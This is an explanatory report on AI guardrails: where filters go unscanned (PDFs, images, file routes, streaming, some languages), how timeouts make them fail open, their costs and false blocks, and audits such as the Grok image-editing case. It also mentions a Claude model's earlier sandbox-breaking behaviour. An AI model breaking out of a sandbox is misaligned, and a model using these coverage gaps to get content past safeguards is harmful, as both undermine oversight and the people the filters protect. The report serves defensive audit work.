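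Content of an unsupported type can go unscanned even under the strict setting. Fiddler accepts images but does not scan them, and it does not guarantee that it will scan the results tools return to an agent, because some gateways never forward them. The same documentation states that with both settings closed, "no request can bypass scanning". That is true when the connection or the detector fails, but an image containing a password would still pass unscanned.

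Other products have similar gaps. Google Cloud does not support screening PDFs and other uploads through the integration, so a developer who wants to screen them has to call Model Armor separately. Microsoft's filter does not cover the prompts and outputs of audio models such as Whisper. The products raise no error in these cases because these are documented limits rather than malfunctions. The travel company with the PDF uploads could have found its gap by reading the documentation.

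### Verdicts that arrive too late

A guardrail that runs before the model makes every user wait. Microsoft says that each point where a guardrail checks traffic on its Foundry platform adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, and suggests that busy services start with only the essential controls. Vendors let customers hide the delay by running the check at the same time as the model or by showing the answer while the check is still running.

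Running the check alongside the model is harmless if the gateway holds the answer until the check returns a result. Fiddler's `during_call` mode does this. TrueFoundry cancels the model call if the input check fails before the model finishes, which also saves money. OpenAI's Guardrails library lets the developer put a check in the "preflight" stage, which finishes before the model starts, or the "input" stage, which runs in parallel with the model. OpenAI gives jailbreak detection as an example of a parallel check.

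Parallel checks are riskier with agents, which can act while the check is still running. Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds, and a fraudster sends it a message with hidden instructions. The model issues a refund after 1.5 seconds. The guardrail correctly returns "block" after 2.4 seconds, too late to stop the refund. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs input guardrails in parallel by default, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools when a guardrail triggers. In its developer guide, OpenAI advises using slower, blocking guardrails when "the cost or risk of starting the main agent is too high". TrueFoundry avoids the problem for tools by always completing the check before the tool runs.

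Streaming, in which the user sees the answer as the model writes it, creates the same difficulty on the output side. Amazon's Bedrock service has two modes, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In the default synchronous mode, the guardrail scans each chunk of text before the user sees it. In asynchronous mode, the user gets each chunk immediately, while the guardrail is still scanning. If the scan finds a violation, the guardrail blocks later chunks, but the user keeps what has already appeared, which could include the ingredients for an explosive. Asynchronous mode also cannot mask personal information, because the user has already seen the text.

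TrueFoundry does not apply output guardrails to streamed answers, because the guardrails need the complete text. It also does not apply guardrails to speech or real-time requests. A developer who turns on streaming to make a chatbot feel quicker therefore removes the output check, probably without thinking of it as a safety decision. The settings still show the guardrail as switched on and set to enforce.

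The consequences of a late verdict can therefore differ by product. In Bedrock's asynchronous mode, the user sees part of a harmful answer. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, an action may already have happened. TrueFoundry gives no output verdict. Only the parallel modes that hold the answer back show the user nothing until the check finishes.

### Systems that fail closed

PolicyGuard, the August 2026 guardrail for coding agents, blocks on every fault that Park and colleagues anticipated, including failed logins and verdicts with an unrecognised value. In their tests, the test software recovered 93 malformed verdicts, about 10% of the total. Without that recovery, the rule would probably have turned all 93 into blocks.

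If the malformed replies were spread evenly, about 56 of them were for harmless prompts. Blocking those prompts would have raised the share of harmless prompts wrongly blocked from 3% to about 13%, while PolicyGuard would have stopped only roughly one more of the 13 sensitive prompts it missed. This poor tradeoff suggests that operators should reduce malformed replies before they turn on a strict rule. The rate of malformed replies depends heavily on the classifier. With the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B gave a malformed reply about 15% of the time, while Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, so blocking on malformed replies would not have wrongly blocked any more harmless prompts for those two in this test.

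KinyaMed, the Kinyarwanda triage system, fails closed when no model is loaded, when the model cannot classify a case, and when it times out. In these cases, the system tells staff to triage by hand and writes nothing to its records, so nobody can mistake an incomplete entry in the queue for a decision. An earlier build used a weak keyword matcher instead. The system has never handled a real patient, so nobody knows how well staff would cope with the errors.

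The developer, Marius Bayizere, did not rule out simple checks altogether. *KinyaMed* describes a layer of fixed rules that runs *before* the model and can only raise a case's urgency. The database rejects any entry in which a rule lowered it. A weak check of this sort can cause false alarms but cannot talk anyone out of a correct one. The old keyword matcher was dangerous because it stood in for the model. A guardrail operator could apply the same idea by letting a keyword list block messages during an outage but never letting it clear them. (The rule list in KinyaMed is empty for now, because no clinician has approved any terms.)

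Failing closed does not help when a guardrail malfunctions without timing out or returning an error. Bayizere found such a fault by accident when the project's test software loaded a model without its tokenizer, the component that turns text into the units a model processes. The software treated every word as unknown, and the model returned its most typical answer each time, with normal-looking probabilities and no error. A guardrail with this fault would answer every message promptly and in the right format, so neither `fail_closed` nor any other setting described here would take effect. If its typical answer were "allow", it would let everything through. Bayizere's test now checks how many words the tokenizer fails to recognise. Regularly sending a guardrail a prompt that it must block would also catch the fault.

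### How often guardrails fail open

Product documentation is good evidence of what a vendor intends its software to do when a guardrail times out or errs, but it cannot show how often that happens. None of the vendor documents discussed here gives a rate. Google's comes closest with "occasionally", which is too vague to estimate a rate from.

The frequency also depends on the operator's choices. Given PolicyGuard's response times, timeouts should be rare with its own ten-second limit. With the homework app's 0.8-second limit, the same classifier would time out on at least one message in twenty and possibly on nearly half, even without an outage. So even a vendor that published its failure rate could not tell an operator what share of requests would go unscreened.

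User reports show that failures happen, though not how often. A user on Microsoft's community forum reported testing the Azure filter with sensitive words in Cantonese and receiving a normal answer with the `content_filter_error` code attached, as the documentation describes. Another member, ItsBhatti (2025), suggested possible causes, including extremely long or complex inputs. ItsBhatti did not diagnose the failure, but if such long inputs do cause it, anyone who can type a long message can make the filter fail.

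A second report is harder to interpret. Klymok (2025) set up a content filter for an agent on Microsoft's Foundry platform and tried to trigger every category, both in the test page and through the API. The filter never triggered, and the agent answered normally. The filter may have failed open, misjudged every test, or never been connected to the agent. The last is quite possible because, according to Microsoft's setup guide, an agent's guardrail overrides the one on the underlying model, so a filter on the model alone would have no effect. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the records of the individual requests and would first check whether they contain the error code.

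## Measurements of the costs that lead operators to switch guardrails off

A guardrail adds delay and computing costs to every request, including harmless ones, and it refuses some innocent questions. These drawbacks are the usual explanations for why an operator would switch a guardrail off. Researchers have measured all three, but few have studied how operators respond to them.

### Delay

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) timed 22 guardrail set-ups on the same collections of prompts. The set-ups were small classifiers, commercial services, and general chatbots instructed to act as moderators. On harmless prompts, the average time ranged from 0.038 seconds for a small classifier to 8.856 seconds for the chatbot Mistral Large when told to reason step by step. Microsoft's Azure filter took 0.068 seconds, Amazon's Bedrock 0.197 and OpenAI's moderation service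 0.259. GPT-4o took about a second with a short prompt and more than four with a reasoning prompt.

Kumar and colleagues work at Enkrypt AI, which makes the two fastest guardrails in the comparison, so I would want somebody else to repeat the test before trusting the ranking. But the slowest set-up took over 200 times as long as the fastest, and no plausible bias would produce a gap that large.

Wang and colleagues measured delay differently, by comparing the response time of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, with and without each guardrail. Most guardrails added no more than half a second. Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta built from a language model, added almost nothing, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that it took 1.5 seconds on harmless prompts. The two teams may have used different versions and hardware, so an operator has to measure a guardrail's delay on their own system rather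 than rely on published figures.

Wang and colleagues also found that the same classifier causes more delay as an output check than as an input check, because an output check runs only after the model finishes writing. An input check can save time when it blocks a request, since the model then writes nothing.

### A delay budget for one reply

Suppose the bank with the support chatbot wants customers to see a complete reply within three seconds. The network and gateway take 0.1 seconds and the model takes 2 seconds to write a short answer, which leaves 0.9 seconds for the input and output checks. In the table, the same guardrail does both checks, and the times are the averages Kumar and colleagues measured on harmless prompts.

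| Guardrail | Both checks (seconds) | Whole reply (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Azure filter | 0.14 | 2.24 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.52 | 2.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short prompt | 1.16 | 3.26 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 1.93 | 4.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning prompt | 15.76 | 17.86 |

(The chatbots in the table are old by now, and current ones will have different timings.)

The first two fit the budget. Gemini 2.0 Flash fits if the bank runs the input check while the model is writing, which cuts the reply time to 2.68 seconds. GPT-4o still narrowly exceeds the budget, at 3.07 seconds.

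Averages understate the difficulty, because one in twenty of PolicyGuard's verdicts took more than 2.4 seconds. If the bank used two checks with those timings, and slow verdicts were independent, nearly one reply in ten would have at least one check that slow (1 − 0.95² = 9.75%). To guarantee three seconds with the checks in sequence, the bank would have to stop waiting for each check after about 0.45 seconds, and PolicyGuard's classifier takes longer than that more than half the time. If the gateway fails open, most messages would then go through without a complete set of verdicts, even though nobody decided to switch anything off.

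Holding an answer for an output check adds more delay when the answer would otherwise be streamed. Suppose the model produces its first words after 0.4 seconds and, without any checks, a customer sees them half a second after pressing Enter. If the gateway holds the whole answer for the output check, the customer sees nothing for 2.24 seconds, even with the Azure timings. Only 0.14 of the extra 1.74 seconds is the guardrail's own work, and the rest is waiting for the model to finish, so a faster classifier would barely help. The bank could drop the output check, show the text before the verdict, or scan the answer in chunks, as Bedrock does by default. Scanning in chunks avoids most of the wait without letting unscreened text through.

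### Computing expense

The best-documented computing costs are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, guardrails trained on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. They were designed mainly to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing, according to Anthropic's summary (2025) of the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The paper estimates that an improved version adds 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The estimate is based on the cost per unit of text and assumes an efficient implementation, so a less efficient one would cost more.

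*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then reduced the compute its classifiers needed. Anthropic first built a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It was harder to fool than the previous pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute. Anthropic next added a first stage, a classifier that needed less compute and passed on only the exchanges that looked suspicious. This brought compute down to 27.8% of what the original pair used. Finally, Anthropic replaced the first-stage classifier with a "probe", a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system used 3.5% as much compute as the original pair.

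Taking 3.5% of 23.7% gives 0.8%, which agrees with the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That appears to be the latest figure the company has published, and it is for traffic to an older model, Claude Opus 4. For an operator that spends $1 million a month running a model, the guardrail's monthly cost would have fallen from $237,000 to about $10,000.

Most operators can't copy this, because a probe needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company renting a model through an API doesn't have. Such a company has to run or rent a separate classifier. The percentage also depends on the main model's size, so a classifier that adds 1% to the cost of running a large model could add 10% to the cost of running a small one.

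A classifier also takes up memory, even when there is little traffic, because the operator has to keep it loaded. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a guardrail that reasons before its verdict used the most graphics-card memory, while several others used almost none. One of these, SmoothLLM, instead multiplies the computation by sending several altered copies of each prompt to the main model.

### Blocked legitimate use

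Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* has the simplest measurements of false blocks. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells AI security products. In early 2025 it sent 1,000 harmless prompts through the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. It used the same language model on all three and set every filter to its strictest level. The input filters blocked 1 prompt on the first platform, 6 on the second and 131 on the third. The 131 included 95 mathematics questions and 25 requests to review computer code.

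Unit 42 chose the strictest settings, so these rates don't show what a customer would see by default. A customer of the third platform could presumably avoid many false blocks by relaxing the threshold, without switching any guardrails off.

Kuamr and colleagues give their results as F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and run from 0 to 1. On a collection of entirely harmless prompts, the score F converts into the share of prompts that the guardrail allowed, which is F/(2 − F). Bedrock scored 0.112 on a public collection called Awesome ChatGPT Prompts. If all of those prompts were harmless, it blocked about 94% of them. It blocked only about 4% of another everyday collection, NoRobots. The difference may arise because many of the "awesome" prompts tell the model to play a role, which is also a common jailbreak technique. Enkrypt AI's small classifier, the fastest guardrail in the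 comparison, blocked about 55% of the same collection, while Azure's filter blocked 1%. (A low rate is not always a good sign, since a filter that never blocked anything would have no false blocks at all.)

Wang and colleagues measured false blocks on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic. The highest false-block rate was 8.3% on the ordinary instructions and 22.1% on the toxic-sounding prompts. They also found that waiting for the model's answer reduces false blocks but adds delay. WildGuard, an open-source classifier, wrongly blocked more than 10% of the toxic-sounding prompts when it saw only the prompt, and less than 5% when it also saw the answer.

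Even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the guardrail catches it. At Unit 42's lowest rate, the guardrail also blocks about 10 harmless requests, and at its highest rate about 1,300. The people who answer customer complaints see these mistakes every day but may go months without seeing the guardrail stop anything dangerous, so they may well come to regard it as a nuisance.

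Anthropic's rates are much lower. In the 2025 paper, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a "shadow deployment", in which a classifier runs on real traffic without acting on its verdicts. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the 0.073% that the same paper gives for Anthropic's own version of the old system. Two of the intermediate designs flagged fewer queries than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

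The guardrails on Claude Fable 5 interfere far more often. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries. Anthropic chose to block almost all biology queries at launch, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier reduced biology blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November, Fable 5.2 made about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

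A block on Fable also disrupts the user less than an ordinary refusal, because an older model answers instead. In the earlier comparison of failing open and failing closed, this lowers L, the loss from refusing a harmless request. An operator with a good fallback can therefore justify a stricter guardrail.

### Switching off with permission

Some vendors let customers weaken or remove a guardrail, on very different terms.

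In *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Rehman (2025) complained that Azure's filter sometimes blocked or altered customers' phone numbers. Transcripts went missing from emails, and text messages went out with wrong or default values. A Microsoft moderator, Anshika Varshney, blamed the default filter, which blocks content of medium severity, and suggested a custom filter with different thresholds. Rehman would need Microsoft's approval for "modified content filtering" to relax the filter further or to have it label content without blocking it.

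According to Google's documentation, the Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. On recent models, including the Gemini 2.5 family, these filters block nothing unless the developer sets a threshold, though protections against some material, such as content that endangers children, always stay on. A developer who never opens the safety settings therefore runs without the adjustable filters, and no record would show anyone disabling them. An investigator could easily mistake this default for a decision by the developer.

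Anthropic decides customer by customer whether to lift safeguards. In June it lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 for approved security organisations and infrastructure providers. It planned a second version for biology researchers, with the biology safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. Organisations can now apply through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Pogorelec, Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. This route doesn't require the cyber program, so a company outside the program may still have made requests without Fable's safeguards.

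The same comparison supports this selection. A bank's security team that wants to attack its own systems is less likely than an anonymous user to intend harm, so p is low. Refusing the team does a lot of harm, so L is high. Both make it more reasonable to let the requests through. But the calculation holds only if the approved people send the requests. If somebody steals the team's login, p rises sharply while the guardrail stays off.

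Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Retaining traffic is a weaker substitute for the missing classifiers because it may reveal misuse only after the model has answered.

A guardrail that is switched off lets the same requests through with or without permission. With an approved exemption, though, a named person has decided beforehand, and recorded, which filter to relax, for whom and why, and ideally for how long and what will replace it. The garden-supplies retailer had none of this, and its change might have left only a line in a configuration history. On Azure, the retailer would have had to apply for the same log-only mode, so there would have been a dated record with a stated reason, and a second organisation would have known about the change.

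A customer with permission to relax a filter may never have done so, or may have relaxed it on more systems than it listed in its application. An investigator therefore needs separate evidence of the permission and of which filters were on when the request arrived.

### Why operators switch guardrails off

The experiments show that guardrails have drawbacks, but not that any particular operator switched one off because of them. Direct evidence of that is scarce, and no published survey appears to have asked operators whether they had disabled a guardrail and why.

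The evidence consists of a handful of statements. The most direct comes from Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, who write that the 2025 system's overhead and refusal rate "limited the deployment viability of their system". Although this comes from an operator, it concerns how widely Anthropic could use the system in the first place, so it is better evidence for undeployed guardrails than for disabled ones. The researchers were also introducing a replacement with lower overhead, which gave them a reason to stress the old system's drawbacks.

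Fable's biology safeguards are evidence that false blocks can lead an operator to change a guardrail, though Anthropic narrowed them and kept them running. Rehman asked for exceptions because the filter was disrupting his business. That is about as close as a public source gets to showing an operator switch off a guardrail because of false blocks, but the thread doesn't record what he did next. Eleven days later he replaced a follow-up post with a note that it no longer applied, so perhaps the problem had gone away.

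The sample is small, and it is skewed because companies publish an explanation when they improve a guardrail but have little reason to announce that they turned one off. The scarcity of admissions is therefore weak evidence that companies seldom turn guardrails off.

Operators also switch guardrails off for reasons unrelated to these costs. Developers do it to test what a model can do, as Anthropic did when it tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could find software vulnerabilities. Engineers may bypass a broken guardrail to end an outage, or leave a filter at a vendor's default of "off". Uber disabled emergency braking in its test cars to avoid erratic driving, which is closer to disabling a guardrail because of false blocks, but a ride-hailing company's decision is little evidence of how often chatbot operators disable guardrails for that reason.

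I suspect false blocks cause more deliberate switch-offs than delay or computing expense do. A false block produces a complaint from an identifiable customer, and switching the guardrail off stops the complaint at once. An operator troubled by delay can often buy a faster classifier or run the check in parallel. Delay probably does more damage by exceeding short time limits on services that fail open than by leading operators to switch guardrails off. If an investigator learns that a guardrail was slow and that somebody disabled it, the slowness is only a possible motive. Confirming it would take a change record from the time or an account from the person who made the change.

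## Audits that compare safeguards across apps, APIs, regions and languages

People outside a company can rarely see its settings or its records of changes, but they can send requests to its AI systems. In a paired audit, the auditor sends the same request by two routes, such as a chatbot's app and its API, and compares the responses. If the app refuses a request that the API answers, the API may lack a guardrail that the app has.

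### What a paired audit can show

Suppose an auditor tests the travel company whose guardrail screens typed messages but not PDFs. She types 50 harmful requests into the app, then uploads the same 50 as PDFs. The app refuses both versions in 29 pairs and answers both in 3. It refuses only the typed version in 17 pairs and only the PDF in one. If the format made no difference, the 18 mismatched pairs would split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 17 to 1 would occur by chance about once in 7,000 audits.

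The route therefore matters, but the audit doesn't show why. The company might use a different model for documents that refuses less often. The settings might differ, for instance if the company's hidden instructions to the model are stricter on one route. Or the PDF route might have no guardrail, which is the case here. An auditor can narrow this down by using the same model version, account and hour of the day for both routes, but companies often don't disclose which model answers in an app. Fable and Mythos are easy to compare only because Anthropic has said they are the same model.

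Both routes refused the same 29 requests, but the PDF route may still lack a guardrail, because the model's safety training could have produced all 29 refusals there. A paired audit can therefore miss an absent guardrail when the model refuses by itself. Chatbots' answers also vary, so a careful auditor first sends each request several times by the same route to learn how many mismatches to expect from chance.

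Even a perfect paired audit would not measure c, the probability that a harmful request arrives on a surface with a guardrail. Calculating c requires the share of harmful traffic on each surface, which only the operator can estimate.

### Grok's image editing in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which SpaceX now owns. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) lists the places where people can use it: a standalone phone app, the website grok.com, and the social network X, where they can also address the public account @grok. An "edit image" option on X sends the user to Grok's app or website, where a "share" button posts the result back on X.

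On about 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users could edit images on X with Grok. Many used it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, or about 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to depict children. The estimate covers images posted on X and excludes those that people made in the app but did not post. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers considered the scale unprecedented because Grok, unlike other chatbots, has a built-in distribution system.

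The companies then announced restrictions in stages. The table combines the court's chronology, the companies' later account to the court, and X's January statement, which DW quoted.

| Date in January | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stricter filters against sexualised images of children | Grok in X and grok.com |
| 9 | Image generation for paying users only | The @grok account |
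| 14 | No editing of real people into revealing clothing | The @grok account, for all users |
| 14 | No images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing | The @grok account and Grok in X, only in countries where such images are illegal |
| 20, at the latest | Limits on images of real people in revealing clothing | The @grok account, Grok in X and grok.com, worldwide |

None of the entries mentions the standalone app, and the court wrote that it was unclear why the measures of 4 and 20 January apparently did not apply there. The payment rule also seems to have been narrow. The court's chronology describes it as covering Grok's image generation in general, but in March a Dutch foundation told the companies that a free Grok account could still produce illegal images.

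Journalists began testing almost at once. The Guardian reported on 16 January that it had used Grok to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted them on X with no sign of moderation.

Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a larger test. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a fuller version of the story, reports that Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%) between 14 and 16 January and in 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. If nothing had changed at xAI, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the figures are only weak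 evidence of an improvement.

The 24 attempts that failed are hard to classify. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it returned a generic error, did not respond, or produced a picture of somebody else. A generic error could come from a guardrail that blocks without explanation, a guardrail that failed closed, or an ordinary outage.

Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which declined all of them, so a company could build a product that refused such requests. Because those products differ from Grok in model, settings and guardrails, the comparison can't identify what Grok lacked.

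Comparing the @grok account with the private chatbot would have been the most useful way to find an uncovered surface. Reuters found that the public account no longer produced the same flood of images while the chatbot still complied, but it published no matching counts for the account. It also didn't specify whether "the Grok chatbot" meant the app, the website or Grok in X. The second batch came a week after the date by which, according to the companies' lawyers, the new limits applied worldwide. The published results are consistent with the reporters having used the app, the limits being narrower than the lawyers suggested, or a guardrail having run and misjudged the requests.

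Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, took the matter to court. On 9 March it used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person, within days of a letter in which the lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted such images. The lawyers asked Offlimits for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. Any paired audit should record these details, because without them nobody can tell which surface failed or repeat the test.

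The court ruled for Offlimits on 26 March. It found that the companies had not shown that their measures were effective and that Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt. It also noted that the companies said child abuse images were "impossible" to generate while arguing that they could not technically guarantee full compliance. This was an interim ruling about plausibility, and the court did not need to decide which guardrail was missing or where.

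According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order bans the use of Grok to undress Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent, and bans child abuse material in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok can produce the banned images. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. X's geographical block depends on where the user is, but part of the order depends on where the person in the picture lives, so blocking users in the Netherlands would not stop someone in Brazil from undressing a Dutch resident.

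### Regulators and the boundary between surfaces

Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, said in February that it could investigate the spread of Grok's images on X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. The Online Safety Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the service. Ofcom could therefore be able to act on a picture that Grok made on X but not on the same picture made by the standalone service. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into both X and xAI.

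Ofcom's *Transparency notice* describes its research in February and March on X and on Grok in X, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. In October, an update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could reach age-restricted pornography on X, and X fixed this. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, on which Ofcom has made no finding.

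The European Union's case is also unfinished. In January, the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle was still urging the Commission to act (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. When a company leaves a surface out of its risk assessment, nobody has to check whether that surface has a guardrail.

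Canada's privacy regulator found that Grok broke privacy law by enabling deepfakes without consent, according to *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* (Mullick, June 2026).

In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX. Virginia alleges that the defendants "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The allegation is untested. X responded with a long public statement about protecting children, described in Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026). Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails were "removed, or never built". An investigator would want to know whether they were disabled or never deployed, but test prompts give the same result either way.

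### Election questions in ten languages

An older audit, from July 2024, came closer to isolating the guardrail. Earlier that year, the research group AI Forensics and a Dutch broadcaster had found that chatbots would suggest disinformation as a campaign strategy. Google and Microsoft responded by adding a layer that refused questions about elections. In *Chatbots*, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues measured how consistently that layer worked.

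For Microsoft's Copilot they wrote 100 ordinary questions, half about the European Parliament election and half about the American one. They put each question to Copilot twice in each of ten languages, 2,000 queries in all. Copilot blocked 502 of the 1,000 European queries and 542 of the 1,000 American ones. The language made a large difference for the European election:

| Language | Share blocked |
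|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Polish | 80% |
| Italian | 74% |
| French | 72% |
| Spanish | 58% |
| German | 28% |
| Greek, Romanian, Swedish, Dutch | 20–30% |

Copilot blocked more than a quarter of the German questions, so the guardrail was running in German but failing to recognise most of them. In the earlier formula, the fault seems to lie mainly in d, the detection rate, and not in c. Another of the group's experiments supports this. When the researchers changed only the name of the election in the question, the share blocked ranged from 62% for "Euro" to 81% for "European parliamentary". A filter that depends on particular words would behave like this, and it would do badly in languages for which nobody had listed enough of them.

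The difference between Google's website and its API looks more like a real absence. The Gemini website refused all ten of the original campaign prompts in April. In July, the researchers sent the English versions to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models through their APIs, and none of the 110 replies was a refusal. The two tests were more than two months apart, so Google could in principle have withdrawn the layer in between. That is unlikely, because the website also refused 98 of 100 other election questions within days of the API test. (ChatGPT's website had no such layer, so OpenAI's API had nothing to lack.)

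The form of Copilot's refusals was also evidence of a separate check. Copilot replaced blocked answers with a stock sentence, which it put in a different element of the web page from ordinary answers. A model declining in its own words would not normally do that. An auditor who saves only the text of the reply would have no record of the page element.

The API had no election layer, but the models' own training still made some difference. Romano and colleagues name five of the eleven models as having directly supplied methods in response to a prompt that asked for a strategy to discourage voting.

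These chatbots are obsolete, and the figures show only how the layers worked in 2024. AlgorithmWatch, which studied chatbots during German regional elections, reports that its work substantially improved Copilot's safeguards in German. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) published an academic account of the audit.

### A larger successor, and what it could not separate

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a much bigger audit in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages. They sent requests to the online models through private network connections in 12 countries. They counted outright refusals ("hard" moderation) separately from "soft" moderation, such as evasive or heavily qualified answers.

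Soft moderation was more common in Zulu than in German (24.9% against 14.3%). In the 2024 audit, by contrast, Copilot had blocked less in most of the less widely spoken languages. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a filter that covers few Zulu words would let harmful requests through, while a model that writes poor Zulu might give vague answers that look evasive. The researchers suggest incomplete training data as one possible cause.

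German political statements sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash from India were moderated about 74% more often, in relative terms, than those sent from Brazil. The language and model name were the same, so the difference looks like the result of a regional setting or filter. But the researchers did not repeat each query several times, so chance may account for part of the gap.

One result shows how hard it is to attribute a difference to a guardrail. The researchers tested DeepSeek V3 both through the company's API and on their own computers, where DeepSeek could not apply a filter. The local copy had a 15.2% higher relative rate of soft moderation, although one might expect more moderation through the API if the company had simply added a guardrail there. Different settings could explain this, and so could the counting method. The researchers recorded an answer that was both hard and soft as hard only,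 so a filter that turned evasive answers into refusals would lower the soft rate.

The choice of judge also affects the results. The team's own classifier found soft moderation in 54% of replies, while two commercial models, used as judges, found it in about 16%. Human checkers mostly agreed with the team's classifier. But one reply it counted as moderated firmly disagreed with a hateful statement, and many people would call that an answer. Two audits that define "moderated" differently could produce different results for a product whose guardrails had not changed.

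Lipphardt and colleagues tested the online models only through their APIs and list not testing the web interfaces as a limitation. Their figures therefore don't show what people see in the apps. Reed Smith's legal guide, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, gives the same caution about recent research on children's exposure to harmful content, which also tested developer APIs. A Canadian audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) instead tested four consumer products, including ChatGPT and Gemini, as the public receives them. That is better evidence of what users meet, but testing either the app or the API alone would not reveal that the other is unprotected.

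### A classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew

A reviewer with access to the company can find out directly whether a guardrail exists. In 2022 the consultancy BSR published a review, commissioned by Meta, of how Facebook and Instagram moderated posts during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. BSR found that Meta removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The Arabic classifier screened people's posts rather than a chatbot's output, but the lack of a Hebrew one is the same kind of gap as a chatbot guardrail missing in one language.

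Meta then developed a Hebrew classifier, but in October 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had not been running it on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly. An outside audit comparing hostile comments in the two languages could have found weaker enforcement in Hebrew both before and after Meta developed the classifier, without revealing that the reason had changed from Meta having no classifier to Meta not using it on those comments.

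### Files and folders that a check never reached

A single product can also screen some types of content and not others. AISIX, a gateway from API7, screens traffic to AI models. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, it checks chat messages but runs no guardrail on its file routes, even if the operator has attached guardrails and set them to fail closed. If a company bans the codename of a secret project, AISIX will block a chat message containing the codename but forward an uploaded file that contains it. The file's usage record has a blank where the guardrail evidence would be, and no warning. API7 advises operators to screen files before they reach the gateway.

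A paired audit works unusually well here. The auditor sends the codename once in a message and once in a file. No model has to answer the upload, so a difference between the two results can't come from a model's willingness to refuse.

AISIX has a second gap that an auditor could isolate almost as cleanly. An operator can attach a guardrail to a model and also place that model in a group that the gateway chooses from. The guardrail then checks requests that name the model but not requests that name the group, even if the gateway picks the same model, unless the operator also attaches the guardrail to the group. Somebody looking at the model's settings would see the guardrail attached and switched on, and would need the name in the original request to tell that it never ran.

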